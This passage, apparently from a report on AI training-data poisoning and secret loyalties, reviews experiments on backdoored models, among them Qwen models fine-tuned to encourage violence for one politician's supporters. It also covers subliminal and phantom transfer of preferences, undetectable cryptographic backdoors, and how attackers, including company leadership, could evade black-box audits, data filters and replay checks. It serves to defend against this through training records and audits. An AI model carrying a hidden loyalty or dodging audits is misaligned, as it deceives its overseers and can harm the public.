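In a second set of experiments, the team resumed the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. When many of them were packed into each batch, the model needed more examples to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to train on the poison in a certain number of separate steps. An attacker has the best chance of escaping a random replay audit by putting undeclared data into only one or two steps. If they are right, an attacker who does this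 needs either more poison or more steps.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones, and the same held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A normal evaluation would find nothing wrong with the poisoned Llama model, because it still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking phrase, and it did about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard language tests.

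Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the German trigger slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases to compare. Earlier evidence on survival is inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survive fine-tuning, but its larger models had trained on unusually little text. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors survive safety training more often in larger models, but those backdoors were inserted after pretraining. Writing gibberish after a fixed string is about as simple as a hidden behaviour can be, and it is unknown whether more complex behaviours, such as serving somebody's interests, require more poisoned documents.

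### A loyalty to one politician

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify AI systems' secret loyalties to institutional leaders as a key risk factor for AI-assisted seizures of power. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes three versions of the attack. In the first, a model always pursues somebody's interests and judges for itself when to act. In the second, it does so only after encountering a password. In the third, the password only removes the model's safety limits, so that an insider can use it to tamper with later models. The first two are dangerous largely because a secretly loyal model that does most of a company's AI research could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems do this research as well as human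 experts.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first models with this general kind of loyalty so they could test ways of finding it. They fine-tuned three versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help a particular politician, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. In all other conversations, it was supposed to act as an ordinary assistant.

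The loyalty was fairly reliable and very selective. At each model size, the models showed the loyal behaviour in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met both conditions. They showed it in at most 5 of 200 conversations in which the user wasn't extreme, and in at most 1 of 100 in which the user supported a different politician. On ordinary chats, their answers were statistically almost the same as before fine-tuning.

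The auditors had only black-box access, meaning that they could talk to the model but not examine its weights. Lamerton and Roger gave them five levels of knowledge and five scripted techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer for it
- writing the first words of what looks like its private notes
- using it as a plain text predictor, without the chat format
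- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Each technique had 30 attempts per model and level. The table covers the first four levels for the three main models.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and when this loyalty activates | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and who benefits from this one | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

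A technique that fails in all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 10 per cent. But the first three rows contain 450 failed attempts for each model, so the techniques don't work at those levels. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that holds long conversations with a model and looks for bad conduct. In 20 audits per model and level, the loyal behaviour appeared only when the auditor knew more than the activation condition.

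At the fifth level, where the auditor knew both the politician and the activation condition, Petri drew out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three loyal models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits even before it was trained to be loyal, because a weak model sometimes goes along with an extremist whoever the politician is. An auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as results for other politicians. When Lamerton and Roger ran the scripted techniques on the 7-billion-weight model, 18 per cent of attempts succeeded with the right politician's name, against 4 to 8 per cent with the names of four others.

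This suggests that an auditor could search for an unknown beneficiary by trying many names and conditions and looking for an unusual combination. But with 200 candidate politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 audits of each combination, the search would take 200,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger think a blind search would take too many audits and suggest starting with the candidates who seem most likely.

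In January 2026, Forethought expected that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of that time. These results are evidence against that for narrow loyalties, although an auditor would have many more chances to notice a loyalty that is always active. An attacker also gains less from a narrow loyalty, because a model that shows its loyalty only to violent extremists can't steer a company's research. Lamerton and Roger's models also acted on their loyalty less reliably when Petri played the extremist than in the written test conversations.

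### Monitoring the training data

Lamerton and Roger then examined the training data instead of questioning the model. They trained three more 7-billion-weight models, each with more ordinary conversations than the last, while keeping the number of poisoned examples each processed roughly constant, at about 48,000. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data. The rater's instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

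| Poisoned share of the data | Loyal behaviour when both conditions held | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

Diluting the poisoned data did not measurably weaken the loyalty. The differences in the second column are within the margin of error. Black-box audits remained ineffective. Even when the auditor knew whom the loyalty benefited, no scripted technique succeeded in more than about 3 per cent of attempts.

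The share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned fell from 71 to 33 per cent. The counts are tiny, but the rater raised exactly two false alarms in every sample, so the share fell because there was less poison to find, not because the rater got worse. Samples of this size should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the top rating caught between a third and a half of them each time. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That works for a hundred conversations, but at the same rate a million conversations would produce 20,000 false alarms.

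The poisoned data in this experiment was also easy to recognize, because it consisted of conversations in which an assistant encourages political violence. A reader who asks a general question about harm will notice those. The examples needed to train a loyalty that favours the same politician in budget advice or news summaries would be less alarming.

### Data whose harm a reader can't see

Some training data can change a model's attitudes without containing anything about them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats, although its training data contained no animals. In another experiment, a teacher with harmful tendencies passed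 them on through its written reasoning, even after the team had filtered out everything that looked harmful.

The effect depended on the teacher and student coming from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. If two models start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The number sequences carry a pattern that affects only a model with nearly the same internal structure.

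That condition offers some protection against outsiders, who often can't use the developer's own base model as a teacher. It doesn't protect against insiders, because developers commonly use their own earlier models to write or filter training data, and those models may derive from the same base model as the new one.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links subliminal learning to LoRA but describes the effect as reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Other teams have found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. If LoRA is the cause, a developer who trains all of a model's weights faces less risk from subliminal learning. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether LoRA is the cause in its models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

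Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that a preference can pass from one model to another through training data even when the models don't share an ancestor. They told a Gemma 3 model to love the United Kingdom and had it give short answers to everyday requests. They deleted every answer that overtly referred to the country, then fine-tuned other models on the rest, including GPT-4.1, which comes from a different developer. These models still became more favourable to the United Kingdom. Two strong defences failed. In one, the team told a language model how the attack worked and what to look for, then had it judge every example. In the other, a separate model paraphrased all the examples. The team could not say which feature of the text carries the preference.

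Questioning the finished models worked better than cleaning the data. Some audits exposed the preference, especially those that asked about it directly, but they did less well when it appeared only after a trigger. This is nearly the reverse of Lamerton and Roger's result, where monitoring the data worked and questioning the model did not. The two attacks differ in that a general fondness for a country shows whenever someone asks about countries, while a loyalty that appears only with an extremist is absent from most conversations. An attacker who combined a narrow condition with invisible data might defeat both defences, but nobody has shown this for a loyalty that leads a model to pursue goals. *Phantom Transfer* changed which country a model praises, but did not make the model work covertly for that country's government.

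Knowing where training data came from can help when reading the data does not. In the cat experiment, the number sequences look innocent, but a record of the prompts and of which model wrote each example would contain the evidence, including the instruction given to the teacher. Forethought also warns that an attacker with access to a half-trained model could design innocuous-looking data specifically for it. As a defence, it proposes accepting text generated during the run only after someone has traced and vetted its origin.

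### Why a correct replay accepts declared poison

Xia and colleagues used simulations to test ReplayAudit on a 200-step training run, with the verifier checking ten steps. When the provider used undeclared data in 1, 5 or 10 steps, the audit caught it about 5, 23 and 41 per cent of the time, respectively. As a control, they also simulated a provider that declared its harmful data, and the audit never caught it, however many steps it affected.

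The zero detection rate follows from the definition of a violation. An audit rejects a step if recomputing it gives a different result from the record. Suppose step 34 includes a planted conversation that the provider declared. The batch matches its hash because the provider trained on that batch. The planted conversation changes the provider's and the verifier's gradients in the same way, so the recomputed weights match too. The record contains no false steps, so the chance of detection is zero however many steps the verifier replays. This result is an assumption of the simulation, not a measurement from a real poisoned run, but the reasoning applies to any method that checks only whether the provider did the declared computation.

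A complete replay that matches exactly at every step still narrows the search, because anything harmful in the weights must then come from the declared data, the declared recipe or the starting weights.

### Backdoors that no inspection of the weights can find

Starting weights are usually random numbers, and cryptographers have shown that for some networks a backdoor can be hidden in them very well. This line of work began with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022). Its backdoors let whoever planted them change the model's output by altering an input very slightly. The weakest verifier in the paper can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Building a backdoor that this verifier can't detect requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography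 depends on the same assumption. For example, a model could respond specially to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which a tester can't forge without the secret key.

A verifier who also has the weights is harder to fool. Goldwasser and colleagues gave two constructions for that case, both limited to networks with one hidden layer, and guaranteed only that no efficient algorithm could tell a backdoored network from an honest one. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a larger class of networks and to language models, using a technique that scrambles a program to hide how it works. The technique is far too slow for practical use, and their scheme requires even honest models to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

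Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, produces far fewer numbers than it receives, and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers can't stretch or shrink the difference between two signals by more than a limited factor.
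- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor makes two very different inputs give nearly the same output. Suppose the first layer takes three numbers and has a single row of weights, (0.70, −1.21, 0.52). The weights add up to 0.01, so raising all three inputs by 1 changes the result by only 0.01. The input (4, 7, 2) gives −4.63, and (5, 8, 3) gives −4.62. The later layers can't magnify this difference much, so the network gives almost the same output for both. The backdoor is the vector (1, 1, 1), which can be added to any input with the same effect.

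Such a vector is easy to find for three numbers, but for thousands of inputs, finding one is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers also rely on these problems. The trainer avoids the search by generating the matrix and the secret vector together, so that the matrix still looks random.

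If a model's first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the statistical difference between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this is 0.1, so a verifier guessing whether a model is honest or backdoored would be right at most about 55 per cent of the time, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. The trainer's pairs of inputs come closer together than anyone else's by a factor of about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β), where β measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch differences. In the example, this factor is at least about 10²⁷/β.

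A verifier with unlimited computing power could find a working vector by trying them all. But honestly trained networks of this type also contain such vectors, so finding one would not show that the trainer knew about it.

Bogdanov and colleagues change only how the trainer generates the first layer. The data and updates stay the same, so a replay from the recorded starting weights would match perfectly. The defence is to require that the starting weights come from a seed the trainer can't choose freely, as in the scheme of Choi and colleagues. The trainer then can't build a matrix around a secret vector. Provenance evidence can therefore establish that the first layer wasn't built this way, which inspecting the finished weights could never do.

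The theorem rules out a general method that certifies any network as free of backdoors by examining it. It doesn't show that a frontier language model could hide an undetectable loyalty, because language models normally train their first layer and use components outside the three conditions. The backdoor also only lets its holder make inputs that the network confuses, such as two different pictures of boots in the team's small demonstration. It doesn't make the network pursue goals on the holder's behalf.

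The construction also has an honest use. A trainer who can produce the secret vector can prove to the public, with only two queries to the network, that it made the model. This would establish who trained the model, but not what data it was trained on.

### Whether a broader loyalty needs more data

Optimists about defense can argue that useful loyalties are harder to plant than simple triggers. An attacker who plants a trigger chooses the signal and the response, but a loyal model has to judge what would help its beneficiary and when to act. Teaching that might take many more examples, which would leave more for someone reading the training data to find.

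The best evidence for this comes from Lamerton and Roger. They planted a plain backdoor, in which a fixed sentence makes the model declare its love for the politician, in the same 7-billion-weight model with the same fine-tuning method. The backdoor hardly worked after 640 examples and worked every time after 896. The narrow loyalty needed the whole training set of about 60,000 conversations, roughly 67 times as many, to reach 70 per cent. But after about 1,000 examples of the backdoor, the model also declared its love in reply to 21 per cent of inputs without the trigger, and it took 16,000 examples to bring this down to 1 per cent. Keeping a backdoor hidden may therefore require more data than making it work.

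This is one comparison, with one loyalty and one method. Part of the larger training set taught the model when not to act, so the figure doesn't isolate how much data the loyalty itself needed. The extra data requirement could also shrink as models improve, if larger models need fewer examples to connect what they already know to a cue. A large model already has a detailed picture of a well-known politician, of what that politician wants and of how a secret supporter would behave, so training may only have to make that connection. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler. The examples never named him, but the model took on his persona when a particular format triggered it. Playing a known character on cue is still much easier than weighing risks and pursuing somebody's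 interests across many kinds of work, and no published experiment has trained a model to do the latter in secret.

Loyalties may also leave different traces from triggers. Almost any string of characters can be a trigger, but only a limited number of people, companies and states could plausibly be the beneficiary of a loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats this limit as a starting point for defenders, and the test with four alternative politicians shows how an auditor could use it. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple classifiers using a model's internal signals could detect the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. Lamerton and Roger did not try such methods on their own models but recommend that others try them.

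Forethought expects defenders to have a strong advantage if a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, because the company can then filter the data and use it to guide audits. Without such a record, Forethought expects audits and protection against swapped weights to be insufficient in the long run.

Even when more data is needed, the amount may still be inconspicuous. If the 60,000 conversations averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.04 per cent of the supervised fine-tuning data for the 8-billion-weight Apertus model. In the most diluted mixture that Lamerton and Roger monitored, the share was about 80 times as large.

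## What an auditor could learn from a complete training record

Suppose a frontier developer gives an auditor an authentic record of a whole training run. The record contains the data in the order the model processed them, the code, the random seeds, a hash of the training state after every step, checkpoints at regular intervals, and the graders, prompts and written principles from post-training. Banerjee and Aarne would add a log of every filter and edit that changed the data, and a record of who approved each release and what tests preceded it. The auditor wants to know whether anything in the record gave the model values that the developer didn't announce.

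### Which methods catch which tampering

The table matches the five places where tampering can occur with the five kinds of evidence. It assumes that the verifier can hash the deployed weights and that each method works as designed, including those nobody has yet run on a frontier model.

| Place of tampering | Replay of 1% of steps | Exact reproduction of the whole run | Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Statistical tests | Hardware attestation |
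|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights swapped after training | Caught | Caught | Caught | Partly caught | Caught |
| Undeclared steps or data | Partly caught | Caught | Caught | Partly caught | Caught |
| Harmful content inside declared data | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Declared objective or recipe | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Parts outside the weights | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly caught |

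Replay, reproduction, proofs and certificates all tie the declared run to a hash of its final weights, so an auditor can detect a swapped file by its different hash. Statistical tests would expose a swap for an unrelated model, but they may miss a secretly fine-tuned copy, which still carries traces of the declared run.

Replaying 1 per cent of the steps catches undeclared training that affects hundreds of steps, but usually misses a single false step. Full reproduction and a complete proof cover every step. Memorization scores reveal skipped data and spliced runs, but not small additions. An enclave that hashes everything it reads can't take in undeclared data, as long as nobody has extracted a signing key.

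All five methods miss harmful declared data and a slanted objective, because both are part of the computation that the methods confirm. A system prompt is not used in training. Attestation can reveal a changed prompt if the enclave signs all the text the model reads, but only to customers who receive the signatures.

For the two rows of misses, someone has to examine the contents of the record, and that work differs by training stage.

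### Pretraining

Pretraining uses by far the most text, and outsiders can add to it. Developers rely on filters to remove poisoned documents, and an auditor with the record could run better filters afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne work out how good such a filter would have to be:

1. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. At 1,150 tokens each, that is about 287,000 tokens.
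2. A model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, needs 100 trillion tokens of text.
3. A filter that removes 99 per cent of the poison lets one poisoned token in a hundred through. The attacker therefore has to insert a hundred times as much, about 29 million tokens, or 0.000029 per cent of the corpus.
4. A filter that removes 99.9 per cent raises this to 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent.

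At 1,150 tokens each, 29 million tokens is about 25,000 documents. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times as large as the biggest one in the experiments, and it uses the crudest kind of backdoor as its example. If a loyalty needed 60,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens, as Lamerton and Roger's did in fine-tuning, the attacker would have to insert 6 billion tokens to get past the same filter. That would give an auditor more to find, but it is still only 0.006 per cent of the corpus. The document length matters little, since Souly and colleagues' 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which would raise the 29 million to 42 million.

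Two further assumptions are less realistic. Banerjee and Aarne count every inserted document as reaching the filter, although they say elsewhere that outsiders can't control whether their text gets into the training set. An outsider may therefore need more documents than they estimate. They also treat the filter's mistakes as random, but an insider who knows the filter could write 250 documents that all pass it, and wouldn't need the other 24,750.

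The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes clean text, but Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that real filters would remove a lot of it. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the clean text, it would flag a trillion tokens, and only about one flagged token in 35,000 would be poison. An auditor therefore can't simply read whatever the filter flags.

The record does allow other checks. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing word frequencies with those in ordinary text, measuring how well an existing model predicts the data, having a capable model read samples, and asking the developer to show where randomly chosen documents came from. They concede that someone could have planted text in the original public source. Accepting only old public datasets would make such an attack impractically slow, but would somewhat reduce the model's performance. The filter needs checking too,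 since an insider might weaken it instead of disguising the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known malicious samples to see whether the filter catches them, and an auditor could do the same with the recorded filter.

The code is short enough for an auditor to read closely, which matters because code written to deceive can pass a replay. A developer could write a "training" program that ignores the gradient and copies in finished weights that are disguised in the data files, and every replay would match. Baker and colleagues would require developers to split the code into a loss function, a gradient function, and a short update rule. The auditor runs each part in isolation and replaces the gradient function with one known to be correct. A developer could then hide something only in the loss function, so the auditor can concentrate on that.

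### Post-training

Post-training involves less text, and the text is easier to judge because a fine-tuning conversation shows directly how the assistant should behave. It is still far too much for people to read. At 20,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 4,000 years to read the 159 billion tokens of Apertus's supervised fine-tuning. An auditor therefore has to rely on samples and on models that read the text.

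Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than pretraining data, because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet rather than from colleagues. They also describe how outsiders could tamper with a model trained on user feedback by deliberately praising a certain kind of answer. The record would list these ratings as ordinary feedback.

The rubrics, principles and grading prompts are the best place for an auditor to start reading. During reinforcement learning, a grader may score millions of answers against a rubric of a few pages, so one sentence added to the rubric can influence more training than thousands of conversations planted in the fine-tuning data.

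A reward model is a neural network that learns to grade answers from people's comparisons of them. Its preferences exist only as weights, so the auditor has no rubric to read. With the complete record, however, the auditor can run the grader directly and could submit 10,000 pairs of answers that are identical except for a politician's name. If the score difference typically varies by about one point from pair to pair, the average difference is accurate to about 0.01 points, so a bias of 0.05 points would be detectable. The same bias would be much harder to notice in the finished model's prose. The auditor still has to guess which names to try, and could miss a bias that appears only on certain subjects.

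Reading a rubric or a set of principles may not be enough either. *Secretly Loyal AIs* suggests that someone might hide a cue in a model's written principles that only a specially prepared model would recognize. It also lists tampering with reinforcement learning environments, though its author doesn't know how that would work in practice. The essay's safeguards are that many employees can read the principles, only a small team can edit them, and several people must approve each change. If the record includes the approvals, an auditor can see who proposed a sentence and who approved it.

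### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly use models to write, filter and grade training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each sample, mainly because of subliminal learning, in which innocent-looking text passes on a trait of the model that wrote it. They also want developers to make sure the model that produced the data isn't compromised, which means checking its own training record.

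If a developer trained model D on conversations that its earlier model C wrote and its earlier model B graded, the auditor also needs the training records of B and C, and then the records of the models that wrote and graded for them. With one writer and one grader per model, going back four generations could require up to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 records. The real number would be smaller, because the same few models would appear repeatedly.

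An auditor who traces training data back through the models that generated it often can't reach a model that learned only from human text. The developer may have deleted an early model's data, or bought access to another company's model whose training is secret. Recent web text also contains a lot of unlabelled chatbot writing, so even a plain pretraining run uses text from unidentified models.

An auditor can check whether the declared model wrote the text in the surviving records by having it generate some of that text again. Baker and colleagues consider exact repetition feasible, but the developer has to record the random seeds, and both the developer and the auditor have to use the same rounding, or whole-number arithmetic that avoids most rounding. The auditor also has to rerun whole batches, because in some mixture-of-experts models the other requests in a batch affect which part of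 the network handles a given request.

A successful repetition shows that model C wrote the conversations in response to the recorded prompts. An auditor could see any hidden instruction in those prompts. If the prompts are harmless but C itself has a hidden loyalty, any evidence of that loyalty is in C's own training record.

### What the record allows later

An auditor who has only the finished weights can study how a model behaves now, but one with a complete training record can also repeat the training with changes and see what happens. Suppose a model favours one company, and 64 suppliers provided its fine-tuning data. The auditor repeats the fine-tuning with data from 32 of them. If the bias appears, its source is among those 32; otherwise it is among the rest. The auditor keeps halving the group of possible sources, while still including the data from cleared suppliers, and after six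 rounds one supplier is left. Repeating each round five times to allow for random variation takes 30 fine-tuning runs. If fine-tuning takes the same share of computing as it did for Apertus, that is about a quarter of the computing used for the original training run.

The search works if one supplier is responsible. An attacker could defeat it by spreading the conversations over many suppliers, because then both halves might contain enough poison to cause the bias, or neither might. The auditor must also be able to recognize the behaviour, so the method does not work for a backdoor whose trigger the auditor does not know.

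An alternative is to trace the behaviour to particular examples. Let g be the gradient from a training example and h the gradient of the loss on a suspicious answer, both at the same checkpoint. A step on the training example changes the loss on the suspicious answer by about

−η · (g · h)

where η is the learning rate. In a model with two weights, suppose h = (3, −1) and η = 0.01. A training example with g = (2, 1) lowers the loss on the suspicious answer by 0.05, so it makes the answer more likely. An example with g = (−1, 2) raises the loss by 0.05. Adding up these effects over the steps at which the model used each example produces a ranking of suspects.

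This calculation needs the data, their order and the checkpoints, which only a record provides. It might find poison that a reader would miss, because it doesn't depend on a document looking suspicious. But the effect of one document among billions is tiny, and the formula leaves out how later steps change the outcome. Banerjee and Aarne consider finding the data behind a known bad behaviour an open problem, though an easier one than filtering out all poison. They know of no technique that detects subliminal learning or the attack in *Phantom Transfer*.

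Tracing also makes repairs less work. If the poison first appears at step 60,000 of 80,000, the developer can restart from an earlier checkpoint and repeat about a quarter of the run. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, engineers find out after nine months that a coding model has been planting security flaws. Nobody can separate its safe code from the unsafe code, so companies have to rewrite all of it. A training record would let the engineers identify other models that had learned from the same data, though it wouldn't repair the code.

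Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can keep code for later analysis, when better methods exist, and that this may deter violations whose benefits take a long time to appear. The same holds for data. Researchers described subliminal learning in 2025. A developer that had kept its fine-tuning data from 2024, with a note of which model wrote what, could go back and look for it, which would be impossible with the weights alone.

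Employees can also check the record against what they know. Large projects involve hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues observe that someone who has never noticed a violation may still know facts that contradict a false declaration. In their procedure, the developer puts its declarations on a computer, and each employee reads the ones about their own work. Representatives of both sides supervise but can't see the screen, so the employer can't intimidate the employee and the verifier can't read trade secrets. An engineer who assembled the fine-tuning data might notice that the record names a supplier she never dealt with. A developer that files a false record therefore has to keep everyone who could notice such discrepancies silent.

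### What changes when the developer writes the recipe

The argument for these gains is that the record lets defenders move last. An attacker can normally study the defences before choosing an attack. But once a poisoned dataset is in a record that nobody can alter, the attack is fixed while the defences keep improving. Forethought suggests this approach in what it calls a rough research note. If new tools had a 10 per cent chance each year of exposing a particular attack, the chance of exposure within five years would be 41 per cent. Someone planning to profit from a secret loyalty for a decade would have to consider that risk.

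This works well against outsiders and ordinary insiders because the company wants to find them, controls the investigation and has no reason to destroy the evidence.

The argument is much weaker if the leadership chose the recipe in order to plant the loyalty. The record is then true, and an engineer checking her part of it finds nothing wrong. The leadership also doesn't need hundreds of silent accomplices. It can ask one team for conversations about economic policy in a certain style, ask another to adjust a rubric, and give both a respectable reason, so only the few people who know the real reason have to lie.

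The leadership can also test its tampering before the recorded training run. Forethought wants researchers to study attackers who can test their poisoned data repeatedly against the defenders' filters and audits, because such attackers are much harder to stop. An outsider would have to steal those tools, but executives can ask for them. They could try twenty recipes on small models, discard every one that an audit flags, and record only the one that passes. If the trials ran on undeclared computers, the auditor would never know about them.

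Retraining a model without a slice of its training data helps an auditor only if someone already suspects that slice, and tracing bad behaviour back to the data requires an example of the behaviour. If a loyalty appears only in rare circumstances, the auditor may have neither a suspect slice nor an example, even with a complete record.

This objection seems right for narrow loyalties but too pessimistic for broad ones. A model that favours the company's founder across many kinds of work has to do so often, and each time it risks giving investigators the example they need. The record is then useful even though the leadership wrote it, because the leadership can no longer change the data to fit a new explanation. This requires someone outside the company to hold a copy. Otherwise the company can delete the data, and a published hash would show that something is missing but not what the data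 contained.

Recording who made each change to the recipe, and why, would also help. An executive who added a sentence to a rubric would have to write down a purpose, and a colleague who knew the purpose was false could say so.

### Why the auditor needs a published standard

An auditor might find this instruction in a grader's rubric: "Prefer answers that do not speculate about the motives of elected officials." It may be there to prevent defamation or to protect the people in office, and both explanations fit the record equally well.

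Tampering is by definition undisclosed, so to identify it the auditor needs a published document that says how the model should treat people, parties and companies, including the developer itself. The developer must publish this document before the training run, and a hash in the record must tie the run to that version. The auditor can then check whether each instruction in the record carries out the document, contradicts it, or has no counterpart in it. A contradiction is strong evidence of tampering or carelessness. If an instruction has no counterpart, the auditor should ask the developer about it, and the answer becomes part of the public account.

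An auditor can't avoid this by measuring the model against a neutral ideal. Banerjee and Aarne warn that people disagree about what counts as neutral and that official assessments of bias easily become political. They also note that in human organizations such as news networks, editorial standards are already hard to tell apart from enforced loyalty. A developer's own text gives everyone the same thing to check, though it doesn't settle what counts as neutral.

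The published standard has to be specific enough for a model or a rubric to violate it. Hardly any rubric contradicts a promise to be fair, but an auditor can test a promise that answers about two heads of government will differ only where the facts differ, by swapping the names. If the standard favours somebody, the loyalty is no longer secret and readers can object to it. Exceptions need to be public too, because a confidential annex would make secret loyalties possible again.

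Earlier versions matter for the same reason. A company could quietly delete a sentence about its executives and then train a model that fully conforms to the new text. Internal approval rules such as those in *Secretly Loyal AIs* guard against one employee doing this, but executives may choose the approvers. Publishing the earlier versions would let people outside the company look for such deletions.

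### The size of the record

The 405 billion weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving a copy of them at 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, and saving one at every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The usual optimizer also keeps two running averages for every weight, which at four bytes each add 3.2 terabytes to every copy. Banerjee and Aarne's list of useful records for each step also includes the gradients, the loss, the settings, the seeds and the batch. They expect keeping all these records to create major storage problems and call for research on a more efficient method.

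The weights take up most of the storage. At roughly four bytes per token, even 100 trillion tokens of text would fit into about 400 terabytes, and the developer needs to store them only once. The step hashes take up only a few megabytes.

A developer can therefore hash every step, save the weights rarely, and recompute the steps in between. For a model with 8 billion weights, Arun and colleagues estimate that 100 checkpoints at four bytes per weight take up a few terabytes, and that each side in a dispute has to repeat less than 1.1 per cent of the training. Jin and colleagues make the same trade-off between storage and computing in AFTUNE. With 405 billion weights, 100 such checkpoints would need about 160 terabytes, which a frontier developer could easily afford. But to inspect the model's state at a step just before a checkpoint, an auditor would have to repeat nearly 1 per cent of the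 run. For a billion-dollar run, that would cost about 10 million dollars, and the inspection would work only if the training was repeatable.

Saving checkpoints also takes time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, describes a training step that normally took about 735 seconds but took 965 when a checkpoint was being saved. Copying a 152-gigabyte model to network storage took about 50 minutes. At that speed, an 810-gigabyte copy would take four and a half hours, although large clusters have much faster storage. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that saving checkpoints and redoing work lost to hardware failures together took up about 2.1 per cent of Llama 3.1 405B's training time. Developers choose how often to save by weighing the time each save takes against the work they would lose in a crash, so an auditor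 who wants more checkpoints is asking them to save more often than they otherwise would.

*What Broke & Why* also describes a storage fault in which a download appears to succeed but the file later vanishes, and the team may go on training from an old checkpoint without noticing. The log would then list the wrong starting weights even if nobody had falsified it. Hashing the weights after the program loads them would reveal the error.

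### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to record than pretraining because an auditor needs more information to reproduce it. To reproduce one answer, the auditor needs the prompt, the weights that generated it, the random seed and the other requests in the batch. To reproduce the answer's effect on training, the auditor also needs the grader's exact version and the score. If the model used tools, the record must include what they returned, since a web search can give different results a month later. Large systems often generate answers on some machines while updating the weights on others, so an answer may come from weights that are several updates old. The record must therefore state which version of the weights generated each answer.

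*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a log that records every move in the learning environment and every update of the weights, with the entries linked in a chain of hashes. An auditor recomputes the chain and replays the environment from the recorded seeds, and a single mismatch invalidates the whole run. According to the paper, passing these tests shows that nobody edited the record afterwards and that the environment responds as recorded. The tests don't show that the claimed training procedure produced the record, because they don't certify the optimizer state, the random-number state or the settings of the surrounding software.

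The auditor also can't rely on a random data order fixed beforehand, because the model writes the data during training. Baker and colleagues think an auditor might instead check that the process for generating the data gives the developer no way to steer the weights, but they don't explain in detail how to do this.

### Secrecy

An auditor may not be allowed to read even an authentic training record, because it can contain medical records, private conversations, licensed books and the methods that give a company its lead. Baker and colleagues therefore favour running the checks inside a jointly secured cluster that releases as little output as possible. In the strictest version, the verifier receives only a yes or a no.

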